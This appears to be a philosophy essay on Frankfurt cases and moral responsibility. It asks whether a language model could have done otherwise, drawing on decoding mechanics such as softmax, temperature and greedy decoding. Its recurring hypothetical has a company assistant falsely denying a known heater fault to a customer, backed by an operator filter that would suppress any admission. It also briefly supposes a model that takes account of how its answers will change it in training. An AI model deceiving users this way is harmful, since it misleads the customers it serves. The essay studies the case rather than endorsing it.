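# Alternate possibilities, Frankfurt cases and whether an AI could have done otherwise

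## The principle, Frankfurt's case and how a language model picks an answer

The principle of alternate possibilities is the claim that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Most philosophers took it for granted until 1969, when Harry Frankfurt published an argument that it is false. The dispute that followed was about human beings, but it also bears on AI. A language model (the kind of program behind assistants like ChatGPT) can run in a way that fixes each of its answers in advance, and companies can add software that would have blocked a different answer from reaching the user.

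The following example recurs throughout. A company that sells heaters puts a language model on its website to answer customers' questions using its product records, which show that one heater has a known fault. A customer asks whether that heater has any known faults (the fault question), and the assistant answers that it has none. The customer has a grievance, much of it against the company, which chose the model and made it available to the public. The narrower puzzle is whether the model could have answered otherwise, and whether blaming it depends on that.

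Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) takes this understanding from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment, indignation and forgiveness. Moral responsibility requires more than causing something, since a burst pipe can cause a flood but is not a fitting target of resentment. It also differs from legal liability, since the company may owe the customer a refund whether or not the software is morally responsible.

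### Why the principle looks obvious

People appeal to something like the principle whenever they say "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice". In the encyclopedia's example, Kurt steals John's lunch at the cafeteria, and normally we would blame him. But if a bully forced him to do it, a neurological disorder drove him to it, or someone had brainwashed him, he no longer seems blameworthy. The common feature appears to be that Kurt had to do what he did. The same goes for severe enough kleptomania, or a brain tumour that leads someone into crime.

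Other arguments start from morality. One is that it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. Another uses the maxim, often associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, it is hard to see how someone could be at fault for failing to do it.

Another proposed requirement for moral responsibility is knowledge. If Kurt had taken John's lunch because he mistook it for his own, most of us would excuse him, even though he could have left it on the table. This is why, in the fault question, the records include the fault. Otherwise the obvious defence of the model would be that it lacked the information, and the question of alternatives would not arise.

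Everyday excuses support the principle less firmly than they seem to. A defender has to say that Kurt is not to blame *because* he lacked alternatives. But someone acting under a compulsion or brainwashing has usually lost other things too, such as the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and perhaps that loss alone is what excuses him. Ordinary cases cannot separate the two explanations because the two losses occur together. A proper test needs someone who has no alternatives but whose capacities are otherwise intact.

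### How determinism turns it into a threat

Determinism is the thesis that the state of a system at one time, with the laws or rules it follows, fixes everything it does later. Joined to the principle, it yields a short argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything.

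Incompatibilists think responsibility cannot exist in a deterministic world, and compatibilists think it can. For a long time both camps agreed that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, but disagreed about whether determinism rules out that ability. Compatibilists proposed readings of "could have done otherwise" that are consistent with determinism, such as "would have done otherwise if they had wanted to". Incompatibilists replied that these readings describe something other than the ability responsibility requires.

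Whether somebody could have done otherwise can depend on what we hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keyne, who hands over his wallet when a mugger demands his money or his life. In one sense he could have refused, because his arm was under his control and he knew exactly what refusing would involve. But Keyne is rational and values his life far above the contents of his wallet, and if we hold that fixed too, he had no other option. According to the entry, it is unclear which sense the principle uses. The same ambiguity arises more sharply for a computer program whose entire state an engineer can write down.

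Determinism about human beings is a hypothesis about physics that people don't need to settle in daily life, but for a language model it is closer to an engineering choice.

### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, noticed that in the usual examples the same circumstances leave a person no alternative and cause the person to act. The bully's threat, for instance, makes it impossible for Kurt to do otherwise and also moves Kurt to act. But circumstances could, in principle, leave a person no alternative while having no part in producing what the person does.

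Frankfurt approached the idea through threats. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. Whether we hold Jones responsible depends on why he acted. He might be so stubborn that he always carries out his decisions, in which case the threat doesn't affect him or take away his alternatives. He might panic, forget his decision and act from terror alone, and then we would hardly blame him. Or he might be a reasonable man who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but who acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thought we should judge this reasonable Jones just as we would if we had never heard about the threat.

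A critic can object that the reasonable Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt changed the example so that this objection no longer applied, without assessing how strong it was.

In the new version, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will go to great lengths to get his way, but he prefers to keep his intentions hidden. He is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and intervenes only if it becomes clear that Jones will decide on something else. In that case, he makes sure that Jones decides on, and does, what Black wants.

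Frankfurt deliberately left those steps open. Black might make an irresistible threat, give Jones a potion, hypnotise him, or directly control the nerve signals in his brain. A reader with a theory of what "could have done otherwise" means can name the conditions under which, on that theory, Jones could not have done otherwise, and then suppose that Black is ready to bring those conditions about. This lets Frankfurt build his counterexample without defining the phrase, and he admitted in a footnote that he had defined neither it nor "morally responsible".

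Black never has to do anything, because Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, and does it.

Frankfurt held that Jones bears exactly the responsibility he would have borne if Black had not been there. Jones could not have avoided the action, because Black would have seen to it either way, but that is not why he acted. In Frankfurt's words, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence". It would be odd to excuse Jones for a bad act, or to deny him praise for a good one, because of a man who stood in the background and did nothing. So the principle is false, and Frankfurt proposed replacing it with a weaker one that excuses people only when they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise.

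Frankfurt also had an explanation of why the principle had seemed so plausible. We accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse because we assume it explains why the person acted. Someone who offered it knowing that it had nothing to do with their reasons would be disingenuous.

In a Frankfurt case, something would have forced the agent to act if he had not done so on his own, but it plays no part in what happens. Black is the counterfactual intervener, the person or device that is ready to step in but never does. The actual sequence consists of the causes that led to the act, which here are Jones's own reasons and his decision.

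To explain how Black knows what Jones is about to decide, Frankfurt supposed that Jones has faced the same choice many times, and that his face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. The twitch is a prior sign, an earlier event that lets Black predict the decision. Frankfurt insisted that this does not assume determinism. It requires some causal link between the twitch and the decision, but the twitch itself need not follow inevitably from anything earlier. Not everyone has found this convincing, and the prior sign became one of the most disputed parts of the story.

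In another footnote, Frankfurt addresses readers who object to a human manipulator imposing his will on Jones. He says they may replace Black with a machine programmed to do what Black does or, if that is still not good enough, with natural forces that involve no design. His argument therefore allowed for a programmed intervener from the start. Asking whether an AI is at fault puts a program in Jones's place as well.

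### How a model produces its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far, such as the company's instructions, the records and the customer's question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a further rule picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Keshet (2026) summarizes these steps in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which argues that no such system is morally responsible for anything.

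Suppose the customer has asked "Does this heater have any known faults?" and only three tokens are in the running for the start of the reply. "No" has a score of 2.0. "Yes" has a score of 1.0. "I", which might begin "I'm not sure", has a score of 0.0. Softmax gives a token with score $s_i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a number called the temperature. With $T = 1$ the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature stretches the gaps between the scores before the exponential acts on them, so the leading token pulls further ahead. Raising it does the reverse.

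| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | always taken | never taken | never taken |

(Some rows add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, a company that asked the same question a hundred times would get a reply beginning "Yes" about 24 times. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programmers use that setting to mean skipping the draw and taking the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The reply then begins with "No" every time, and it would even if "No" scored 1.01 and "Yes" scored 1.00.

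Sampling sometimes leaves only one token available, because many systems trim the list before drawing from it. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, "No" and "Yes" stay on the list and "I" is removed. With the threshold at 0.6, only "No" stays, so the draw has one possible result.

The 24 per cent also does not show that the model had the ability to answer "Yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is merely possible from what is in someone's power. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has jumped to float in mid-air, but she has no power to do so. A random draw makes a different answer possible, but leaves open whether giving that answer was in the model's power in any sense that matters for blame. In practice, a deterministic formula usually generates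 the draw from a seed number, so reusing the seed reproduces the draw.

### Temperature zero in practice

Commercial services can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, attribute the varying order to parallel hardware, where many processors work at once and do not always finish in the same sequence. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the processing that turns a prompt into scores almost never depends on which processor finishes first. It attributes the variation to batch size instead. A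 server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch varies with traffic and affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines asked one open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change made processing slower, and a separate test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

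The Thinking Machines experiment is good evidence for the suspected cause, because removing it removed the variation. A customer may see the answer change from one hour to the next for no visible reason, but the server as a whole is still deterministic, because the same full set of requests produces the same outputs. Karelin and colleagues suggest that this kind of unrepeatability might be a basis for real novelty and agency in AI. Their test is whether the randomness does constructive work, and they say the randomness fails if engineers can remove it without affecting how the system behaves. Thinking Machines removed it but did not compare the quality of the answers before and after. Still, there is no obvious reason a fixed order of addition would make a model worse. The effect on the fault question is probably negligible anyway, because rounding changes the answer only when two tokens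 are almost tied, and "No" leads "Yes" by a full point.

Many users are also losing the option of greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. Its guide to the earlier Claude Opus 5 says that any non-default value has produced an error on Opus models since Opus 4.7, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. People who run an open model on their own machines, as the Thinking Machines team did, can still set temperature to any value.

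So strictly deterministic assistants exist, though they are no longer typical. The leading models usually write out some reasoning before they reply, and if the software samples those tokens, chance can enter long before the "No". The scores for "No" and "Yes" then depend on those earlier random draws.

### Two versions of the fault question

In the version that raises the problem of determinism, the heater company runs its assistant with greedy decoding on software that keeps the arithmetic fixed. "No" has the highest score, so the assistant gives the denial, and it will do so every time the same program runs on the same text. If we hold everything fixed, including every digit of every score, the model could not have answered "Yes", though it might have done so if the customer had worded the question differently. The same problem arose with Keyne and his wallet, but here nobody can appeal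 to hidden physics or an unexplored brain. People still disagree about what the model could have done, even though they can inspect all the parameters and the rule.

The other version adds an output filter, a separate program that checks a model's text and blocks or replaces what it disallows. The operator, the company that deploys the assistant, does not want customers to hear about the fault, so it sets up a filter that would replace any admission of the fault with the same denial, word for word. The model produces the denial unaided, and the filter lets it through. The customer would have read the same words if the model had admitted the fault. This holds whether the model samples or decodes greedily, because the filter would have replaced a "Yes" however likely the model was to produce it.

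This looks much like the case of Black and Jones, in the version from Frankfurt's footnote where a programmed machine replaces Black. The match is imperfect because Black would step in before Jones decides, whereas this filter reads text the model has already written. But the filter played no part in producing the denial, so an engineer who cited it to defend the model would still be offering the kind of excuse Frankfurt thought worthless.

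Greedy decoding is different, because the rule that rules out "Yes" also selects "No". The bully's threat likewise both leaves Kurt no alternative and motivates him to act. So someone could accept everything Frankfurt said about Black and still think that a deterministic model has an excuse. The two versions need to be discussed separately, and writers who treat them as one tend to claim more than Frankfurt's example supports.

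There are four main positions on whether the model is morally responsible for its denial. The first is that it is not, because responsibility requires alternatives and a deterministic model has none. The second is that responsibility does require alternatives, but even a deterministic model has them in the sense of "could have" that we use when we talk about agents. Frankfurt's followers hold that responsibility never required alternatives, and that we should look instead at how the model actually came to give its answer. Others, including Keshet, think a language model does not act at all, so there is nothing to blame it for, whatever else it could have produced.

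## The view that a deterministic model has no alternatives and so no responsibility

This defence of the heater assistant rests on two claims: it could not have answered "Yes", and nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid. The philosophers best known for arguing one or the other, including Peter van Inwagen, Carl Ginet, David Widerker and Robert Kane, were writing about people, but the same thought readily comes up about machines. In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an essay for The Conversation, Danks and Kirby (2024) describe a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on its way to a passenger. Its code and sensor data determine what it does, and they remark that it "seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice".

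Danks and Kirby go on to describe how medieval theologians divided a decision between the intellect, which supplies the options, and the will, which picks one. On this view, if the intellect supplies only one option, the person could not do otherwise and is not responsible. Danks and Kirby say the taxi has a kind of will whenever it meets something its developers never programmed it for, such as an oddly painted crosswalk, and they hold it responsible in those cases. By that test, the heater assistant might well be responsible too, provided nobody at the company told it to deny the fault. But an outcome can be the only possible one even if the developers did not foresee it. Under greedy decoding, for example, the model outputs the token with the highest score whether or not anyone knows beforehand which token that is.

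### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's consequence argument (1983) is the best-known case that determinism removes alternatives. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. We have no say over either, so we have no say over our acts. *The Consequence Argument* describes the core idea as "a transfer of powerlessness".

Greedy decoding fits this pattern closely. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), it is deterministic only if the weights (the numbers learned in training), the prompt, the numerical environment and the decoding settings all stay fixed.

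Let $S$ be the state before the reply begins (the weights and the prompt), $R$ the rule (the arithmetic and the instruction to take the top token), and $A$ the fact that the reply begins with "No". The symbol $\Box$ means "necessarily", and $Np$ means that $p$ is true and the model never had any choice about whether $p$. Van Inwagen used two rules of inference. Rule α lets us infer $Np$ from $\Box p$, since nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Rule β lets us infer $Nq$ from $Np$ and $N(p \rightarrow q)$.

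1. $\Box((S \land R) \rightarrow A)$, because greedy decoding is deterministic.
2. $\Box(S \rightarrow (R \rightarrow A))$, which is step 1 rearranged.
3. $N(S \rightarrow (R \rightarrow A))$, from step 2 by rule α.
4. $N(S)$, because the model chose neither its weights nor the customer's question.
5. $N(R \rightarrow A)$, from steps 3 and 4 by rule β.
6. $N(R)$, because the operator chose the decoding rule.
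7. $N(A)$, from steps 5 and 6 by rule β.

The rest of the reply is determined in the same way. The second token depends partly on the first, which the model produced but had no choice about. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is in the same position, as long as the software decodes the reasoning greedily too.

In van Inwagen's original, $N$ means that no one ever had a choice. That would be false here, because engineers chose much of $S$ and $R$, so in the machine version $N$ has to mean only that the model never had a choice. This version faces an objection that the original avoids. The distant past lies outside a person, but the weights are more or less what the model *is*, and depending on who someone is hardly restricts their decisions. A defender can answer by moving $S$ back in time, to the training data, the starting values of the weights and the engineers' decisions.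 The model had no say over any of these, or over any chance involved in training.

Rule β has a flaw. Suppose Ann leaves a coin untossed. The coin does not land heads, and nothing she could have done would have guaranteed heads, so on one reading she had no choice about that. The same goes for tails. Rules α and β then imply that she had no choice about the coin landing on neither side, which is false, since she could have tossed it. The standard repair is to say that someone has no choice about $p$ only if nothing they could have done *might* have made $p$ false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that this makes both premises stronger and therefore easier to deny, and shows that strengthening one of them is enough. The repair adds little difficulty in the case of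 the heater assistant. Nothing it could have done might have altered its weights or the customer's question, because both were in place before it produced anything.

The meaning of "choice" remains open to dispute, since many compatibilists think someone can have a choice about something that the past and the laws of nature settle. Those who accept the argument also apply it to people, so those among them who believe that people are responsible conclude that some human decisions are undetermined.

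### Excuses, and the maxim that "ought" implies "can"

The consequence argument shows at most that the assistant had no alternative. To conclude that the assistant is therefore excused, a defender of the argument also needs the principle of alternate possibilities. Everyday excuses support that principle only weakly, because someone who was brainwashed into stealing, for example, has usually lost more than the ability to do otherwise.

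Everyday practice can count against the principle that responsibility requires alternatives. Nobody knows whether determinism is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that, if we relied on the principle, we would have to suspend judgement about everyone until physicists settled the matter. It would be absurd to tell a fraud victim to wait for that before blaming the con artist. Defenders can reply that we properly ignore determinism in ordinary life, or that we assume it is false and would stop blaming people if we came to believe it. Experiments on whether people assign responsibility under explicit determinism have had mixed results. A greedily decoded assistant is a harder case for anyone who thinks determinism is irrelevant to blame, because the operator knows the assistant is deterministic and can look up the setting.

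An appeal to fairness adds little support for the principle of alternate possibilities, because "It is unfair to blame someone for what they could not avoid" nearly restates it. A person who doubts the principle will probably doubt the claim about fairness too.

The maxim that "ought" implies "can" gives a more substantial argument. In the encyclopedia's version, Kristin robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
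2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
3. So if she is blameworthy for robbing it, she could have refrained.

If we replace Kristin with the assistant, the conclusion is that the assistant is blameworthy for the denial only if it could have refrained from giving it.

Most people will accept the first premise, though some cases seem to count against it. A nurse who gives a patient the cure, believing it to be poison, seems blameworthy for doing exactly what the patient needed. The fault question doesn't raise this problem, because the answer was false and left the customer worse off.

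The second premise is the maxim. *The W-Defense Defended* (Capes 2024) supports the idea behind the maxim with a case in which Sandy and George see a child drowning. Sandy can swim out, but George can't because he is recovering from open-heart surgery. We can reasonably expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child, and the obvious explanation is that only Sandy can.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the maxim, using an example of Frankfurt's. Stanley decides to keep completely still. Without his knowledge, someone has arranged for him to be paralyzed if he shows any inclination to move. If something morally important depended on his moving, Fischer thinks Stanley could be to blame for staying still, although he could not have moved. Capes answers that Stanley could at least have tried to move, or seriously considered it, and that if he is to blame for anything, it is for failing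 to do that. This seems to me to describe Stanley's lapse correctly, but it gives no grounds for blaming the assistant, which under greedy decoding could not even have started to admit the fault.

The argument covers only blame. Someone who acts well has done what they ought to do, so the maxim does not obviously require that they could have done something else.

### "What should he have done instead?"

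Widerker turned a similar thought into a challenge to Frankfurt. Suppose Jones decides on his own to break a promise, but a neuroscientist would have made him decide that way if he hadn't. Frankfurt blames Jones. Widerker asks what Jones should have done instead, and argues that we can't say he should have not decided to break the promise, because that was not in his power.

Capes sets out the reasoning in two premises. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect them not to do it, and that expectation would not have been reasonable if they could not have avoided the act. The first premise gets some support from the fact that we can defend ourselves against blame by showing that what was expected of us was unreasonable. For example, if a man expects his friend to drop all her other friends and spend every moment with him, she doesn't deserve blame for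 falling short, because his expectation was unreasonable.

Frankfurt replied that a person can be blameworthy for something nobody could reasonably have expected them to avoid. The neuroscientist, like Black, had nothing to do with why Jones acted. Michael McKenna, who sides with Frankfurt, adds that we should look at what Jones actually did, which was to break his word for selfish reasons, knowing it was wrong. But McKenna admits that Widerker's challenge draws on a real intuition that Frankfurt's side cannot accommodate.

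Capes tries to satisfy both sides by arguing that Jones could not have avoided deciding to break the promise, but could have avoided deciding to *on his own*, in which case the neuroscientist would have forced him. Jones is therefore to blame only for deciding on his own. Kane has called this separation artificial. Capes answers that the two premises give a reason for it, since we could reasonably have expected Jones to avoid deciding on his own to break the promise, but not to avoid deciding to break it at all.

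If asked Widerker's question about the heater assistant, a customer can easily reply that it should have mentioned the fault, which was in the records. Whether that reply works depends on the version of the case. Frankfurt's answer is available where an idle filter would have replaced an admission, but not under greedy decoding, where the rule that excludes "Yes" also produces the "No". Capes's compromise also fails under greedy decoding, since the assistant could not have avoided giving the denial on its own. Widerker's challenge is therefore harder to meet there than in the case he devised it for. It was still reasonable for the customer to expect an honest answer, but the defender will say the customer expected it of the company, much as we expect a clock to keep time and complain to the clockmaker if it doesn't.

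Ginet defends the principle by another route, a dilemma for Frankfurt cases that Loutensock (2021), in *Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases*, considers invalid.

### Could training supply the earlier choices?

The principle as stated so far is too strict even for its defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and punches someone. By then he could not help it, but we blame him because he drank willingly. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could not do otherwise when he refused to recant. If his conscience really compelled him, he may still deserve credit for the struggles through which he formed that conscience.

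To allow for such cases, the philosopher Alfred Mele suggested a historical clause. Under this clause, a person who could not have done otherwise at the time can still be responsible if they acted from a character partly shaped by their own earlier actions, taken when they could have done otherwise.

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, bases a theory of free will on this idea. He agrees with Frankfurt that people can be responsible for particular acts they could not have avoided. But he thinks they must have formed their own wills to some degree through undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions. Otherwise, they could never have done anything to become a different kind of person. On this account, an assistant that could only say "No" today might be responsible for saying it if it had earlier helped to make itself the kind of model that says "No".

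Most of training cannot play that role. In the first stage, software runs the model on human-written text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The model does nothing in this stage that could pass for a choice. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is a better candidate. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Generating these answers normally involves random sampling, so the weights alone do not determine them. If the assistant's readiness to deny faults grew out of denials that it happened to produce in training and that scored well, the assistant somewhat resembles a person who slid into the habit of lying.

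The resemblance is not close. Tom had some idea of what drink did to him, whereas a model can go through reinforcement learning without representing that its answers will change it. Other people set the scores, and a random draw decides which answers it tries. A model that recognised it was in training, and took into account how its answers would change it, would come closer to what Kane describes. But it would be acting on tendencies left by earlier training, and those trace back to a stage when the model only predicted text written by other people.

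Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, finds the same regress in machines that rewrite their own code, since a machine has to judge each change by standards that came from its original design. In his wider argument, he uses Kane's notion of covert nonconstraining control, in which manipulators give someone desires that lead them to do what the manipulators want. Courtenage thinks designers control every machine in this way. He exempts companies, which are also designed, because their members have wills of their own and can change the company's goals.

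Courtenage only partly supports the principle. He accepts that a person whose options someone else has secretly narrowed can still be responsible, as long as they do what they genuinely want, which is essentially Frankfurt's verdict. He bases the excuse on where the wants came from. He also concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine enough freedom, as with a robot built to make people happy that has to learn for itself how, but he does not say how general the design must be. A language model is hard to place. It is very unlike the philosopher Susan Wolf's imagined "perfect android", which *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* describes as having a programmer continually attached to it to set its responses. But companies also deliberately train their assistants towards particular kinds of answer.

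Hakli and Mäkelä take the historical point furthest in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but they still doubt that it would be responsible. They rely on Mele's examples of psychological twins, two people with identical minds. One twin acquired her values authentically, while manipulators installed the other's. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that only the first is autonomous and that a robot is like the second.

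The comparison is weak because manipulators who change an adult override values she already had, whereas a model has no values before training. In that respect it is more like a child, who also does not choose where its first values come from. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves describe a boy whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier, and who becomes a mercenary, has a crisis and ends as a peace activist. If a robot could change in the same way using capacities that engineers gave it, the fact that it was built would be a poor reason to treat it differently from the boy. Kane could still insist that the boy made an undetermined choice at some point. But then the robot would be excused because it lacked alternatives, and the fact that it was designed would add little.

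### Why sampling does not restore responsibility

It may seem that the operator could solve the whole problem by raising the temperature so that the assistant sometimes answers "Yes". Courtenage discusses a similar proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count some artificial agents as free partly because they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently.

People who hold this view reply that a random draw does not give the model control. Suppose two customers ask the fault question, and the software draws "No" for one and "Yes" for the other. The weights, the text and the probabilities are the same in both conversations. If the model is to blame in the first and not in the second, only the draw can explain the difference. If a seed number generates the draw, we can include the seed in $S$ and run the consequence argument as before.

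Courtenage considers a person who rolls a die to decide whether to do something harmful. That person is responsible because they chose to use the die. A model did not choose to sample, and its designers also built in the instruction to follow the result.

But chance does not always excuse. Kane imagines a husband who swings his arm at his wife's glass table, meaning to break it, while indeterminacy in his nerves leaves open whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, "Chance did it, not me" is a poor excuse, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane's self-forming actions need more than this, as in his example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and is torn between stopping to help and going on. She wants to do both, and each desire creates the noise that the other has to overcome, so whichever she chooses, she acts for reasons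 of her own that she endorses at the time.

On Kane's account, choosing between "No" and "Yes" with a random number does not involve the kind of indeterminism that free will requires, even if the assistant's probabilities for the two answers look like competing motives. A separate generator supplies the number after the model has computed its scores, and the model makes no effort to get one answer to win.

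## The view that a deterministic model still has alternatives

Many compatibilists accept the principle of alternate possibilities but deny that determinism rules out alternatives. If they are right, the heater assistant could have answered "Yes" even though greedy decoding guaranteed it would answer "No". Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "could have" means.

### What we hold fixed

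The standard account of words like "can" and "must" goes back to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, and the philosopher David Lewis held a similar view. On this account, something can happen if it is compatible with a certain set of facts, which are usually clear from the conversation. Kaiserman gives the example "Tom can't speak French" in *Alternative possibilities in context*. It might mean that the rules forbid it, that Tom never learned the language, that he has lost his larynx, or that someone has gagged him.

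When we say what someone could have done, we usually hold some facts fixed, but not what they actually did. Anybody could have done almost anything if we hold nothing fixed, and nobody could ever have done otherwise if we hold fixed what they actually did. Lewis noticed how easily people slip into holding the actual outcome fixed when they ask whether a time traveller could kill his younger self. Kratzer imagines a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. Given the whole situation, including everything about the murderer's character, the answer is trivially no, so the judge is presumably asking what was possible given only some aspects of the situation.

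For the fault question under greedy decoding, the answers come out like this:

| What we hold fixed | Could the assistant have answered "Yes"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the decoding rule and every digit of the arithmetic | No | "No" has the highest score, and the rule takes it |
| The weights and the prompt, but not the decoding | Yes | At temperature 1, about 24 replies in 100 would begin with "Yes" |
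| The weights alone | Almost certainly | Some other wording of the question or the records would put "Yes" ahead |
| The model's goals and information only | It depends on the goals | A loose aim of pleasing the customer leaves both answers open, but a firm aim of hiding faults may not |

These answers do not conflict, because each holds a different set of facts fixed. The consequence argument holds fixed the entire past and the laws of nature. A compatibilist can accept that a deterministic agent could not have done otherwise in that sense, and add that we rarely use "could have done otherwise" so strictly.

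It still sounds absurd to say "the program guaranteed the denial, but the model could have told the truth". Kaiserman explains this with an idea from Lewis's work on knowledge. Ordinarily, most of us know that we have hands. But when a philosopher asks whether we can rule out being a brain in a vat, a stricter standard applies, and "I know I have hands" starts to sound false. Similarly, mentioning determinism prompts us to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, so the alternatives we had taken for granted seem to disappear.

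Blame is presumably less flexible than this. Kaiserman describes Jane, who runs over a neighbour's cat after glimpsing it, hearing it mew and ignoring the shouts of onlookers. A sceptic's claim that she didn't *know* it was there, since she might have been hallucinating, would not excuse her, because blame requires a more ordinary kind of knowledge. A defender of the principle can likewise say that blame requires a more ordinary kind of alternative, but must then say which kind and why that kind matters.

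The temperature setting is a poor basis for saying that a model could have answered differently, since sampling gives the model no more control over its answer. The last two rows of the table are a better basis, and most compatibilist accounts of "could have" correspond roughly to one or the other.

### "It would have, if it had chosen to"

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended the best-known compatibilist reading, the conditional analysis. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) attributes to them the view that an agent is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. For example, Kurt could have left John's lunch alone if and only if he would have left it alone had he chosen to. An agent can have this ability even if determinism is true, because determinism is compatible with the claim that a different choice would have led to a different act.

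It is unclear what counts as choosing for a language model. If choosing a token means giving it the highest score, the analysis amounts to the claim that the reply would have begun with "Yes" if "Yes" had scored highest, which only describes greedy decoding. The analysis has more content for a model that writes out its reasoning first. It then implies that the assistant would have mentioned the fault if it had concluded in its reasoning that it should. This claim can be tested, and it might be false if the final reply tends not to follow the reasoning.

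The classic objection to the conditional analysis concerns a man in a coma. He might well walk if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it would be wrong to say that he is able to walk now. The assistant seems to be in a similar position if greedy decoding also fixed its reasoning. Perhaps it would have admitted the fault if it had decided to, but that leaves open whether it could have decided to. Applying the analysis again gives "it would have decided to if it had chosen to decide to", which raises the same question about that choice.

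Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that some artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are "interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive". This distinguishes the assistant from the man in the coma, since nothing we tell him will lead him to choose to walk, whereas a change in the records or in the customer's question might well change the assistant's conclusion. An incompatibilist will answer that those are different situations, and that the customer's complaint is about the actual one.

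The philosophers Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett think this reply is mistaken about how we find out what anything can do. As Whittle reports, they argue that we learn nothing by examining exactly the same case repeatedly, and that we learn about abilities from similar cases. With greedy decoding, an engineer could run an identical prompt a thousand times, get a thousand identical denials, and still not know whether the model is good at reporting faults. To find out, she would have to vary the question, as researchers do when they test models. This is a good argument about evidence, but it does not show that an ability we discover in this way is the one that blame requires.

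### Abilities that an idle intervener leaves in place

More recent compatibilists, including Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, have replaced the simple conditional with dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as the fragility of a glass. It remains even when something stops it from showing. Fara points out that wood, which is disposed to burn when heated, keeps this disposition in a vacuum chamber, where it will not burn. Philosophers say that the chamber *masks* the disposition.

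Fara defines an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries to do it. He argues that Black would mask Jones's ability to do otherwise but does not remove it. If so, Frankfurt's example does not refute the principle, because Jones was able to do otherwise. An output filter would also mask an ability without removing it. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the assistant keeps whatever makes it capable of reading a record and reporting a fault. Greedy decoding does not remove the ability either, because a disposition can exist in a deterministic world even if it is never triggered, as with a fragile glass that nobody drops.

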